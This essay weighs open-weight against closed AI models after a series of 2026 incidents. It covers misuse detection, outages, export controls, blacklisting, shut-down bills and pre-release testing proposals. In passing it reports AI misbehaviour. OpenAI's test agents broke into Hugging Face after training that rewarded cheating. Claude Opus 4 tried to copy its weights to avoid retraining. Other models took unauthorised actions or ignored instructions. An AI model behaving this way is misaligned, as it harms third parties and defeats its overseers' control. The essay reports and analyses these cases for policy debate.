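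Hugging Face noticed the attack by itself, so publishing the model would not have helped with detection. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. It found out only because OpenAI searched its own records and came forward. If a stranger had been running an open-weight model on a rented server, Hugging Face would have had the same traces of the attack but might never have learned who was behind it.

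It helps a victim to have someone to hold responsible. Artzi points out that Hugging Face afterwards asked OpenAI for $100 million in a proposed "settlement", apparently as a gift to its platform. Artzi considers the request self-interested. But a victim is unlikely to get any settlement from an unknown operator, and the developer of an open-weight model could reply that it had no control over what others did with the model.

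This advantage depends on the developer's candour. *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) describes another case, which OpenAI called a "misalignment". The Australian government did not hear about the Medicare breach for 83 days. These delays support the signatories' claim that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. A duty to report incidents quickly would address these delays more directly than publishing the weights, because the government would not have learned from the weights whose agent had been in its portal.

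Some advocates think the break-in is a reason to widen access to powerful models. ORF America's *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem* argues that nobody can predict the next victim when models pursue goals their developers did not set. Any organisation with an internet connection may have to defend itself, so ORF America wants more of them to have models that are good at security work. The point about unpredictable victims is convincing, and it exposes a weakness of trusted access programmes that admit only organisations thought to be important. But developers could also widen access by vetting more organisations, so the argument supports publishing weights mainly because some defenders need to keep their records in-house.

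### Misuse by customers

The espionage campaign of 2025 and the thefts of 2026 help advocates of open weights least. Anthropic ended them by searching its logs, closing accounts and warning victims. A developer that releases a model's weights can't do any of this when people run copies privately.

Advocates can correctly reply that these powers often took effect only after attackers had taken large amounts of data, but stopping an attacker late still limits the damage. An affiliate of ShinyHunters who loses a stolen API key has to find another, an interruption that someone with a downloaded model never faces.

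The group behind the 2025 campaign used Claude even though Anthropic could watch what it did and weaker models were available for download. It may have underestimated the monitoring, but it probably also wanted the better model. If so, the capability gap indirectly protected some victims by drawing attackers to services where someone could catch them. As open-weight models improve, attackers have less reason to accept that risk.

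Publishing the weights of the strongest models would probably also have increased their misuse. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos and credits the models' safeguards. If it is right, publishing the weights of Mythos 5 in June would have removed the main obstacle to such hacking. Even if the reason was instead that criminals had too little time with these models, publication would have given them as much time as they wanted.

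### Single points of failure

The signatories argue that closed models put advanced AI in the hands of a few providers, making each one a single point of failure, a part whose breakdown stops everything that depends on it. The June order is the best evidence for this. One directive to one company cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, including Americans whom the order did not cover.

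Willison thinks it is reasonable, given what happened to Fable 5, for the signatories to try to prevent restrictions justified on safety grounds. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) more bluntly describes the government as "freaking out over nothing". Anthropic's own account, in which less capable models found the same flaws, supports this view of the order.

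The benefit of a second supplier is easy to calculate. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each of two AI services is unavailable on 1% of days. A business that depends on one of them loses about 3.7 days a year. If it can switch, it loses only the time when both are down:

*0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or about 53 minutes a year*

This assumes that the two fail independently. Two American closed providers might fail together, because the same government could order both to stop, or both might rent servers from the same cloud company. An open-weight model running on the business's own machines has fewer such causes of failure in common with a closed provider, and Brookings adds that it keeps working when the internet connection or the cloud goes down. It is therefore a particularly good backup, even for a business that normally prefers a closed model.

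However, the spare model has to be good enough, and someone has to have tested it beforehand. An open-weight model can also be a point of failure if many products depend on it. Artzi hopes that a "pluralism of models" would keep AI from degenerating into a single way of thinking. Publishing one very popular model would not provide this benefit, which depends on having several different models.

No one can switch off open weights, which makes them both a good backup and a lasting danger. In June that would have been an advantage. But if a model really did help people make biological weapons, the public would want someone to be able to withdraw it. The June case therefore shows that governments can use a recall badly, but it doesn't show that nobody should be able to recall a model.

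### What if an open-weight model did the same?

Critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same incidents. Keeping the weights private did not cause OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google's models to misbehave, so an equally capable open-weight model might misbehave in the same way. It would run on thousands of machines whose owners often have no security team, and its developer could not monitor any of them.

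Researchers were familiar with this kind of misbehaviour before 2026. According to Platformer, a technology newsletter, Claude Opus 4 tried to copy its weights elsewhere during a test that led it to believe a hostile group would retrain it. Anthropic caught the attempt in a controlled setting. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also in a test, but the developer lost control of the test environment.

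The critics' argument has a gap, because a model can match another in ability without sharing its tendencies. AISI rated Kimi K3.1 Pro about level with Claude Mythos 5 at hacking, but that rating does not show whether Kimi would be as reckless. OpenAI traced part of its agents' behaviour to training that had rewarded cheating. Another developer might have avoided this mistake, or made it without noticing. GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests, which is cause for concern.

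The claim that nobody would be watching is stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic had full logs, large security teams and good reason to look, and both overlooked break-ins for weeks or months. A small company that lets an agent run overnight on a downloaded model is unlikely to do better. But it would also run far fewer agents with far less computing power than OpenAI did, and it would seldom have a reason to train its agent for hacking. Each operator would probably pose less danger than OpenAI's test did, but there would be many more operators.

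Advocates answer that outsiders could find such faults sooner in an open-weight model. Brookings contrasts systems that anyone can examine with closed ones, whose inner workings only company insiders can see. Frank expects people to flag safety risks faster in an open ecosystem. The closed developers' record gives this argument some support. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other people's systems in January, and Anthropic found out in August. A university group with the weights could have run similar exercises in the meantime, with the classifiers off, and varied the conditions to see what triggered the attacks. But earlier discovery helps only if people act on it, since a repaired open model protects only those who install it.

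Outsiders can also examine a model before release. AISI saw Mythos 5 take unauthorised actions in one of its own tests, which did not require a public release. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the company gave four outside organisations early access to its Inkling models, which it published this summer. One of them, Apollo Research, tested for scheming, sabotage and the ability to recognise evaluations. Thinking Machines also trained a copy for misuse, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss, and concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add materially to the risk from existing open-weight models. Inkling is not among the most capable models, so this decision was easier than it would be for a more capable future model, but the company did get outside scrutiny while it could still decide not to publish.

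### Why the known cases cannot rank the two kinds of model

Both sides count incidents, and the counts look bad for closed models. The public knows of many hacking campaigns that used Claude and very few that used a downloaded model. One reason is that providers of closed models have usage data, which developers of downloaded models lack. According to The Decoder, AI laboratories know from this data that people are already attempting cyber and biological misuse with closed models.

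Differences in detection can greatly distort comparisons of misuse. Suppose criminals run 100 misuse campaigns on closed models and 100 on open-weight models, and investigators detect 60 of the campaigns on closed models and 5 of those on open-weight models. If the public hears only about the detected campaigns, closed models appear to be misused 12 times as often, although the true numbers are equal.

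Working backwards from known cases requires the detection rate:

*actual campaigns = known campaigns ÷ share detected*

The table applies this to the same known cases, 60 on closed models and 5 on open-weight models. It keeps the detection rate for closed models at 60%, which implies 100 actual campaigns, and varies the rate for open-weight models. All the numbers are invented.

| Share detected on open-weight models | Actual campaigns on open-weight models | Actual campaigns on closed models | Which kind had more misuse? |
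|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 ÷ 0.01 = 500 | 100 | Open-weight |
| 5% | 5 ÷ 0.05 = 100 | 100 | Neither |
| 25% | 5 ÷ 0.25 = 20 | 100 | Closed |

Nobody knows the detection rates for open and closed models, so the known cases cannot show which kind is misused more often. Critics of open weights have no more basis for assuming 500 hidden campaigns than advocates have for assuming 20.

A similar bias affects reports of break-ins by developers' own agents. Anthropic found its cases only by going back through old test runs. A developer that never reviews its old runs will have nothing to report and may look safer than one that does.

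Criminals can also make the bias worse by choosing the tools on which they are hardest to detect, as has happened with child sexual abuse images. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, cites the Internet Watch Foundation's observation that offenders still prefer open models, because these run offline on the offender's own device and leave few chances for moderation or detection. The foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, can see this partly because it starts from the images in circulation and does not depend on a provider's logs.

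Hacking leaves less evidence of which tool was used, so even a clear rise in attacks would be hard to interpret. Lambert (2026) ran into this problem at the end of October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Lambert had argued in an earlier article on GLM-5.3 that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. Then came what some called "Black October", a wave of critical flaws in widely used software such as GitLab, followed by a large theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

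Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted he was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive and difficult adjustment ahead. His response is fair because the evidence is unclear. The October events do not show that open weights caused more harm, because defenders and users of closed models were also finding flaws at a record rate. But they do weaken Lambert's earlier argument from the absence of visible harm in September.

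### Is frontier development the nearer danger?

Some people who worry about AI think the argument over open weights distracts from a worse problem. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) made this case in November on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. The author works for a company that serves open-weight models and says so in the first line.

danielms fears that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build stronger successors that do the same in turn, will end in an AI that nobody can contain. In danielms's view, current open-weight models are not capable enough to start this process and cannot work by themselves for long enough. Even with better models, companies behind the frontier would lack the enormous computing power that AI research also requires. The leading laboratories have that power, and their internal models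 are well ahead at AI research, by a margin that danielms thinks is probably growing. danielms concludes that governments should stop frontier development, and that this does not require a ban on open weights. The companies will not restrain themselves, so danielms favors outside regulation and cites the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in Congress that would pause advanced AI development.

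The Hugging Face break-in fits this view better than it fits the usual case for open weights. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model inside a company with the resources to train its successor, and a rule about publishing weights would not have applied to that model.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has less at stake, also supports the point about computing power. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he recalls opposing OpenAI's 2016 plan to share its work openly. At the time, he and others expected that anyone with a leaked algorithm could become a frontier laboratory. Now, people who download a model can use it but mostly cannot improve on it.

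One objection is that "not immediate" may mean only a few months. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, stresses AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail by four to seven months at hacking, and wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. danielms could answer that this estimate doesn't measure the gap in AI research, and that downloading a model doesn't provide a data centre. That is a good answer about self-improvement but a much weaker one about crime, because a criminal who wants to hack a hospital needs neither a data centre nor a self-improving AI.

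Halting frontier development would not remove that danger either. Open-weight developers would keep catching up, and within months anyone could download a model as capable as today's best closed ones. If the halt also covered Chinese developers, it would prevent more dangerous models from following, but defenders would still have to cope with the models that already existed.

#### Waiting for a warning

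Alexander reaches a similar position on open weights for a different reason. Alexander argues that people dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly once one has begun, so safety advocates should use their limited influence only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. A superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win, so there might be no small disaster to learn from. Criminals with open-weight models would cause visible damage early, and governments would then act. Alexander does not expect open weights to be sustainable in the long run but is willing to wait until that becomes clear.

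This argument is hardest to make for biology. Alexander notes that the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups is zero, and expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An attack that killed two people instead of one would then cause enough alarm for governments to act. Alexander concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attacks between those two points.

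A rough calculation shows how serious this concession is. If attacks happen at random, then

*chance of at least one attack = 1 − e^(−attacks per year × years)*

where *e* is about 2.718. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone attempts a biological attack once every two years and that AI takes six months to go from doubling an attacker's effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand. The chance of a warning in that time is 1 − e^(−0.5 × 0.5), or about 22%. With four attempts a year, it would be about 86%. Alexander expects AI to increase the number of attempts as well as their effect, which would make a warning more likely, and thinks hacking alone would probably alarm governments enough.

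The essay also gives too little weight to the fact that a release is permanent. A government that bans open weights after the first disaster can stop the next release, but the model used in the disaster will stay on people's machines. Waiting is therefore safe only if the models published by then cannot do much more harm than that disaster did. That is plausible for hacking, where victims can repair their systems, but much riskier to assume for biology.

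#### Publishing as a brake

Others share danielms's distrust of the leading laboratories but think the remedy is more openness. Willison (2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, who objects that Anthropic uses its best model for frontier research while trying to prevent others from doing so. Howard thinks this increases an already dangerous imbalance of power. Howard says a company that believes in slowing down should bar its own staff from using its best model for such work. But Howard would personally rather open up recursive self-improvement to everyone than slow it, which danielms would presumably find alarming.

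Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, proposes a law requiring any model offered to the public to have open weights. Gold, who builds AI infrastructure, expects this to slow the leading companies, presumably because they could no longer charge high prices for a model that any host could offer. Gold presents the law as a test of Amodei's sincerity, since Amodei had just called for pacing frontier AI development.

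The proposal would exempt internal and research models, however, so it would not have covered the experimental model that attacked Hugging Face. It might also encourage companies to keep their best models private and sell only what the models produce. And it would have put the weights of Claude Fable 5 on the internet on 9 June. Slowing frontier development somewhat might be very valuable, but slowing it this way would add to the misuse that critics of open weights fear most.

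### Rules for both

It is possible to worry about both frontier development and open release. The tests Amodei calls for would cover capable models, both open and closed. In Anthropic's published reply to the July letter, he also concedes that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because criminals seldom operate as legitimate businesses.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in this debate, and Masnick notes that it has never released an open-weight model. But Thinking Machines, which has the opposite interest, accepts much of the same reasoning. It calls safe open-weight models public goods but opposes publishing weights indiscriminately, because release is irreversible and nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more. It wants developers to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. A model too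 risky to publish today may be safe later, once defenders have had time to prepare.

The year's incidents support rules for both open and closed models, though not identical ones. Any developer whose agents can break into real systems needs to contain them, monitor them and tell victims promptly when something goes wrong. A hosted model also needs monitoring after launch, when most of its misuse happens and the provider can still respond. The developer of an open-weight model has to do most of this work before publication, because it cannot withdraw the model afterwards.

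## Could governments limit access to published weights?

In July 2026 officials in Washington were discussing how to discourage or stop Americans from using Chinese open-weight models. The options reported in newspapers included blacklisting, official security warnings and perhaps an executive order on open models, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote that the administration seemed certain to blacklist some Chinese companies.

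By late November the Trump administration had taken no punitive action over the matter, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report. Officials were considering a milder step, which would require American companies that use Chinese models to disclose this on their websites. They hoped to discourage the practice without restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not tell whether the idea was gaining support. Zhou counts procurement bans among the steps Washington has taken, but these bind only public bodies and their suppliers. In September Reuters found a federal website that used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

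Much of the officials' complaint was about distillation. Axios reported that Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, regards Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft. Bessent also said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but the government had no detailed safety standards for American models. Sanctions can punish a company for distillation without making the models it has already published harder to get.

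The table compares the main measures a government could take.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it cannot reach | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on business use | Companies in the country | Criminals and anyone abroad | Loss of cheap, capable models |
| Ban on hosting | Cloud companies and model hosts in the country | Copies on private or foreign servers | Loss of access for those without hardware |
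| Export controls on weights | Domestic developers, before they publish | Weights already public, foreign models, misuse at home | Fewer domestic open models |
| Trade blacklisting | Companies that deal with the developer | Existing copies | Legal uncertainty, loss of commercial licences |
| Shut-down power | Developers and hosts that the government can find | Private copies | Sudden loss of a service |

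### Barring companies from using a model

In a statement Anthropic published, Dario Amodei objects to a ban on business use because he says criminals would ignore it and the companies that obeyed it were never the danger. He adds that the ban would protect American AI companies from competition. Anthropic is one of those companies, so on this point he is arguing against its commercial interest.

His argument is sound about misuse, but some officials have other worries. AsiaOne reports a fear in Washington that Beijing is using cheap models to make American companies dependent on Chinese AI. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, says risks remain even when a company runs a Chinese model on its own infrastructure. One possible risk is a hidden behaviour that the developer trained into the weights. A ban on business use would reduce such risks because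 it would apply directly to the companies it is meant to protect.

Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, are investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI, and have sent letters to the kind of companies a ban would affect. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent. DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi. Anysphere built Composer 2, a model for its Cursor programming tool, on a version of Kimi.

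The last example shows that a model's nationality can be hard to define. Thomson Reuters, which owns Reuters, also uses Qwen and says it has "substantially retrained" the model. A regulator would have to decide how much retraining turns a Chinese model into an American one, and would often have to rely on a company's own account of where its model came from. A disclosure rule has the same problem, although mistakes would harm companies less.

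The Open Source Initiative expects a ban to hurt mainly startups and other businesses that chose open models because they could control them. Many would have to buy access from a few closed providers instead. The organisation, which exists to promote open source, also cites research that found no evidence that open-weight models are more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones. That claim goes too far, as it is hard to reconcile with the thousands of altered models that Casper and colleagues counted.

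It also warns that a ban would stop Americans from examining models that remained available to everyone else. Whether it did would depend on how Congress or the administration worded it. A ban on commercial use could leave CAISI and universities free to test Chinese models. A ban on downloading them would stop most independent research unless it included exceptions, and would have denied defenders such as Hugging Face the model they used to investigate the July break-in. Uren opposes an outright ban partly for that reason.

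### Barring cloud companies from hosting it

A hosting ban would apply to the companies that run models for other people. If American hosts had to drop a model and Hugging Face had to stop distributing it, criminals and businesses in the United States would lose most of the convenient ways to use it. A hosting ban is the best answer to Amodei's point because it doesn't depend on criminals obeying the law. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls but argues that the companies providing access to models are often best placed to act.

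Masnick compares the July proposals to the campaign against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, and says officials used nearly identical arguments for both. The TikTok law put pressure on app stores and hosting companies, much as a hosting ban would. But TikTok is a single service with one owner, whereas hosts in other countries can offer the same published weights, and a criminal can load them onto a rented server. To stop that use of rented servers, cloud companies would have to inspect what their customers run, which would intrude on every lawful customer too.

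How much misuse a hosting ban prevented would depend on who was responsible for it:

*share of misuse that remains = s + (1 − s) × r*

Here *s* is the share of misuse that already relies on private or foreign copies, and *r* is the share of the rest that moves to such copies after the ban. As an invented example, if *s* is 10% and *r* is 30% for novices, 37% of their misuse remains (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3). If *s* is 70% and *r* is 90% for organised criminals, 97% of theirs remains. Whatever the real numbers, a ban would almost certainly deter casual users far more than professionals, so it would help most if novices were the main danger, as they may be in biology.

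A ban would also remove the services where misuse is easiest to notice. Requiring hosts to screen requests and check who their customers are would keep those services available and burden lawful users less than a ban would.

A hosting ban could badly hurt companies that have been careful with their data. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs its Chinese models only through approved providers based in the United States, which keeps its data separate from the developer. A ban would end this arrangement. If using the models stayed legal, some smaller companies might send their data to the developer's own service in China instead, which is what officials most want to avoid.

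### Export controls

Export controls usually stop goods or technology from leaving a country. US regulations include a category, 4E091, for the weights of advanced AI models. According to Tech Policy Press, its licence requirements have so far not applied to open-weight models because nobody can contain a file's distribution after publication. The Commerce Department isn't currently enforcing those requirements.

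Khawam, writing for the legal website Lawfare, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, meaning places where a government can stop something by controlling a few companies. The June order against Anthropic had a chokepoint because Anthropic ran the models on its own servers and could turn them off. There is no chokepoint once weights are published, because anyone can copy the file. By this reasoning, controls on open-weight models would have to apply earlier, when the developer is still buying or renting chips, or has trained a model but not yet published it.

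The Commerce Department tightened its export controls on chips in November. The new controls cover advanced chips and some foreign data centres that give customers remote access to computing power, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Amodei says limits on chips would help indirectly against misuse by making it harder to train models beyond the reach of US law.

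Chip controls can slow the development of the next model but don't affect existing copies of GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. They may also give Chinese companies another reason to publish their weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that developers with few chips struggle to serve customers while training their next models. A company in that position can publish its weights and let others provide the computing power.

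The United States could instead require a licence before an American company publishes weights. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who wants a copy, which would end open access. The controls would also do little about misuse within the United States. A developer could not publish a model for Americans alone, because anyone with a copy could share it worldwide.

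Such a licence might also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication, so a licensing system would probably need clear criteria and quick judicial review to survive a legal challenge. These protections could also prevent a repeat of June, when the government gave Anthropic few reasons for its order.

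### Blacklisting the developer

Exporting American goods, software or technology to a company on the Entity List requires a licence. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* describes how listing a laboratory would affect Americans' access to its models. This effect would come largely from companies' caution, because downloading a model sends nothing to its developer.

The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, saying the company was helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu later published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Hugging Face, an American company, could still use GLM-5.2 in July. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy American technology, but it probably wouldn't stop Americans from using Kimi.

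Treasury sanctions could go further by barring most business with a company. Their effect on users would depend partly on the model's licence. Kimi K3's licence requires large companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, which sanctions would presumably prevent, while GLM-5.2's MIT licence requires no further contact with Zhipu. Sanctions might therefore remove a Kimi model from large American hosts but have much less effect on the use of a model with a permissive licence. Even so, many companies' lawyers would advise against using either.

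Blacklisting makes more sense as a way to deter distillation, but how much it could achieve is disputed. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, did not think distillation could explain the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The remark is more persuasive because OpenAI would gain from restrictions on Moonshot. If Ball is right, a company that stopped distilling could still publish a very capable model.

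### Shut-down powers

In *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models. It appeared on 23 July, two days after OpenAI said its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

The government can cut off access to a hosted model with one order to one company, as Anthropic's customers found in June. To stop people from using a model they have already downloaded, it would have to identify everyone who runs a copy and order each of them to stop. It could order American hosts and download sites to remove the model, but that would amount to a hosting ban, with the same gaps.

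The shut-down power might not have prevented the incident that prompted the bill, because OpenAI recognised the break-in only after it had ended. A government that relied on OpenAI for information would have known even less. Such powers are more useful when a danger is known and continuing, and when a developer refuses to act.

If a government shuts down a model by mistake, customers are harmed, so the power to shut models down needs a standard of evidence and a quick way to appeal, particularly if hospitals or utilities come to depend on the models.

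### What China might do

American measures have limited effect partly because the strongest open-weight models come from China. Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights. Webster infers that officials did not consider the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, since the government did not stop them.

On 17 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them, and disagrees with some listeners who took Xi's words as a commitment to open weights whatever the risks. Xi also called for stronger awareness of risk and for AI to stay secure and controllable, and closed by urging better measures against loss of control.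 The phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed.

Beijing has had good reasons to allow the releases. The releases showed that Chinese developers were closer to the frontier than many people thought, and they put Chinese models into products around the world. They attract investors and talent to Chinese startups, and may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. They also undercut the high prices of American companies that benefit from US chip controls. Zhipu's director of product, Zixuan Li, whom Uren quotes, gave a simpler reason in 2025, saying that for the time being people would not use the company's models unless they were open.

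Webster doubts the common prediction that Beijing will change course once open models help dissidents, because the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach people, and the best models need expensive hardware. Webster finds cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger. Chinese companies and government offices also run software with flaws, and a criminal can use a Chinese model against them. In August, Webster could cite British and American tests in which Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models at hacking. Those results are less reassuring now, because in November AISI rated Kimi K3.1 Pro about level with Claude Mythos 5.

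On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

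The exemption reflects the futility of restricting exports of a file that is already available worldwide. The licensing rule may matter more, because it could let officials object before a company publishes its next model. CNAS, a Washington think tank, saw the draft as a sign of a possible shift in Beijing's long support for open weights. Releases have continued so far, with Moonshot publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the proposal. A simplified licence could be a formality or a real check, depending on how officials use it.

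### If the United States acts alone

Raschka's scores for 3 December were 337 for the best open-weight model and 323 for the best American one. They give a rough idea of what an American limit would do while Chinese releases continue. The table shows the strongest open-weight model each group could use under different policies, assuming that criminals ignore the rules and businesses follow them.

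| Policy | Criminals | Law-abiding American businesses |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 337 | 337 |
| US bars new American releases | 337 | 337 |
| US bars businesses from using Chinese models | 337 | 323 |
| US does both | 337 | 323, with no newer American models to follow |

None of these policies lowers the figures in the first column. A ban on new American releases would affect criminals only if an American company was about to publish a model better than the best Chinese one, either in general or for a particular purpose such as virology. The index measures general ability, so it could miss an advantage in a single field. It also leaves out a hosting ban, which might stop some criminals from using the best model even though the file remained available.

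Over time, an American limit would also affect other countries. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably couldn't slow China and would shift worldwide use of open models towards Chinese ones. Most governments, universities and startups cannot train a leading model themselves, and many cannot afford to rely entirely on closed models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's approach to that of the telecommunications company Huawei. In Sharma's account, China gives the weights away, sells the products around them and profits from the dependence that follows. That dependence may not follow, because customers can still run a downloaded model on non-Chinese hardware, but having fewer American alternatives would make it more likely.

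These arguments against acting alone do not show that open-weight models should be exempt from all safety rules. In criticizing the July industry campaign, Tech Policy Press agrees that banning open models is a terrible idea but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. An American rule requiring this would bind Amazon and Meta directly. It could apply to Moonshot only through the company's business in the United States, and Moonshot could give up that business and publish in China.

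Limits on the most dangerous releases would therefore need China's agreement. Amodei says safety testing would also have to be global to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because China has as much to lose from them as anyone. The October draft gives this some support, since its stated aims include preventing misuse. But China would be giving up a strategy that has worked well for its companies, and the United States might have to offer something in return, possibly a concession on chips, where Amodei wants tighter limits.

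## What could be required before weights are released?

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, it holds every copy. It can retrain the model, keep it behind a hosted service or cancel the release, and its decision will apply to every future user. A rule that applies before release is easier to enforce than one that applies afterward because it only has to bind one company.

Developers currently decide by their own standards whether to release a model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives an example of the result. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4, a closed model, might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on a set of general benchmarks, and DeepSeek published R1's weights with few restrictions. General benchmarks are a poor guide to weapons knowledge,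 so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4, but no common standard required DeepSeek to check whether it was.

### The proposals side by side

In his reply to the July letter, Dario Amodei asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and Politico published in October, shows how the company would put this into law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson said the bill contains proposals Anthropic has been promoting to lawmakers since June.

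Members of Congress have proposed three bills, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with a Republican sponsor, is a discussion draft released on 2 December, Targeted News Service reported. Senator Adam Schiff wrote the MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan proposed the revised FRONTIER Act.

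The BSA described what it wants in a July letter to the Senate Commerce Committee (BSA 2026) and in its August post on open models. Researchers have made two further proposals, *Beyond the Binary* and the November framework by Tse and colleagues.

| Proposal | Which models | What test | Who decides | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | Frontier models | Regular checks by outside evaluators, whom the developer may pay | Commerce Department, which must convince a court | A block, if the risk is catastrophic and imminent |
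| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models, before internal or public use | Tests by government staff inside the company | Commerce Secretary | A block, fines, liability for harm to outsiders |
| FRONTIER Act | Advanced models | Checks by independent organisations | Commerce Department regulator | A block, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Checks by independent organisations | Commerce Department regulator | No release without approval |
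| BSA | Models that pass both a compute and a capability threshold | An evaluation for serious national security risks | Government, under one national law | Duties that fit each company's role |
| Özcan and colleagues | Models above limits that safety institutes set | Tests against specific threats | The developer, under common standards | Downloads for vetted researchers only |
| Tse and colleagues | Open-weight models near the frontier | Worst-case and marginal-risk tests | The developer | Full release, staged release or none |

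As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the three bills base their main duties on a model's capabilities, not on how its developer releases it. Suppose Amazon wants to publish a more capable successor to Ergo that all three bills cover. Under the MONITOR Act, Amazon would need an outside check and then the regulator's approval. Under the SAFE AI Act, government staff would test the model before Amazon used it, even internally, the model would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could stop its publication. The FRONTIER Act would also bring in outside checkers and let the government act against a dangerous model, but it would set no federal standard for Amazon to meet.

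### Which models a rule would cover

A rule covering every open release would burden students and hobbyists for no benefit, so each proposal needs a way to identify the dangerous models.

Revenue is the simplest test of which developers a rule should cover, and probably the worst for open weights. An earlier House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That threshold spares companies that could not afford the paperwork. But a developer that gives its models away may earn very little from them, and a model's ability to break into a hospital's computers does not depend on its developer's income.

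Computing power is a better guide, since more capable models usually take more of it to train. The European Union's AI Act relies on it, presuming that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common approximation shows what that means:

*training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens*

GLM-5.2 uses about 40 billion parameters for each token. A model that uses that many would cross the EU's training compute threshold after training on about 42 trillion tokens (10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 40 billion)).

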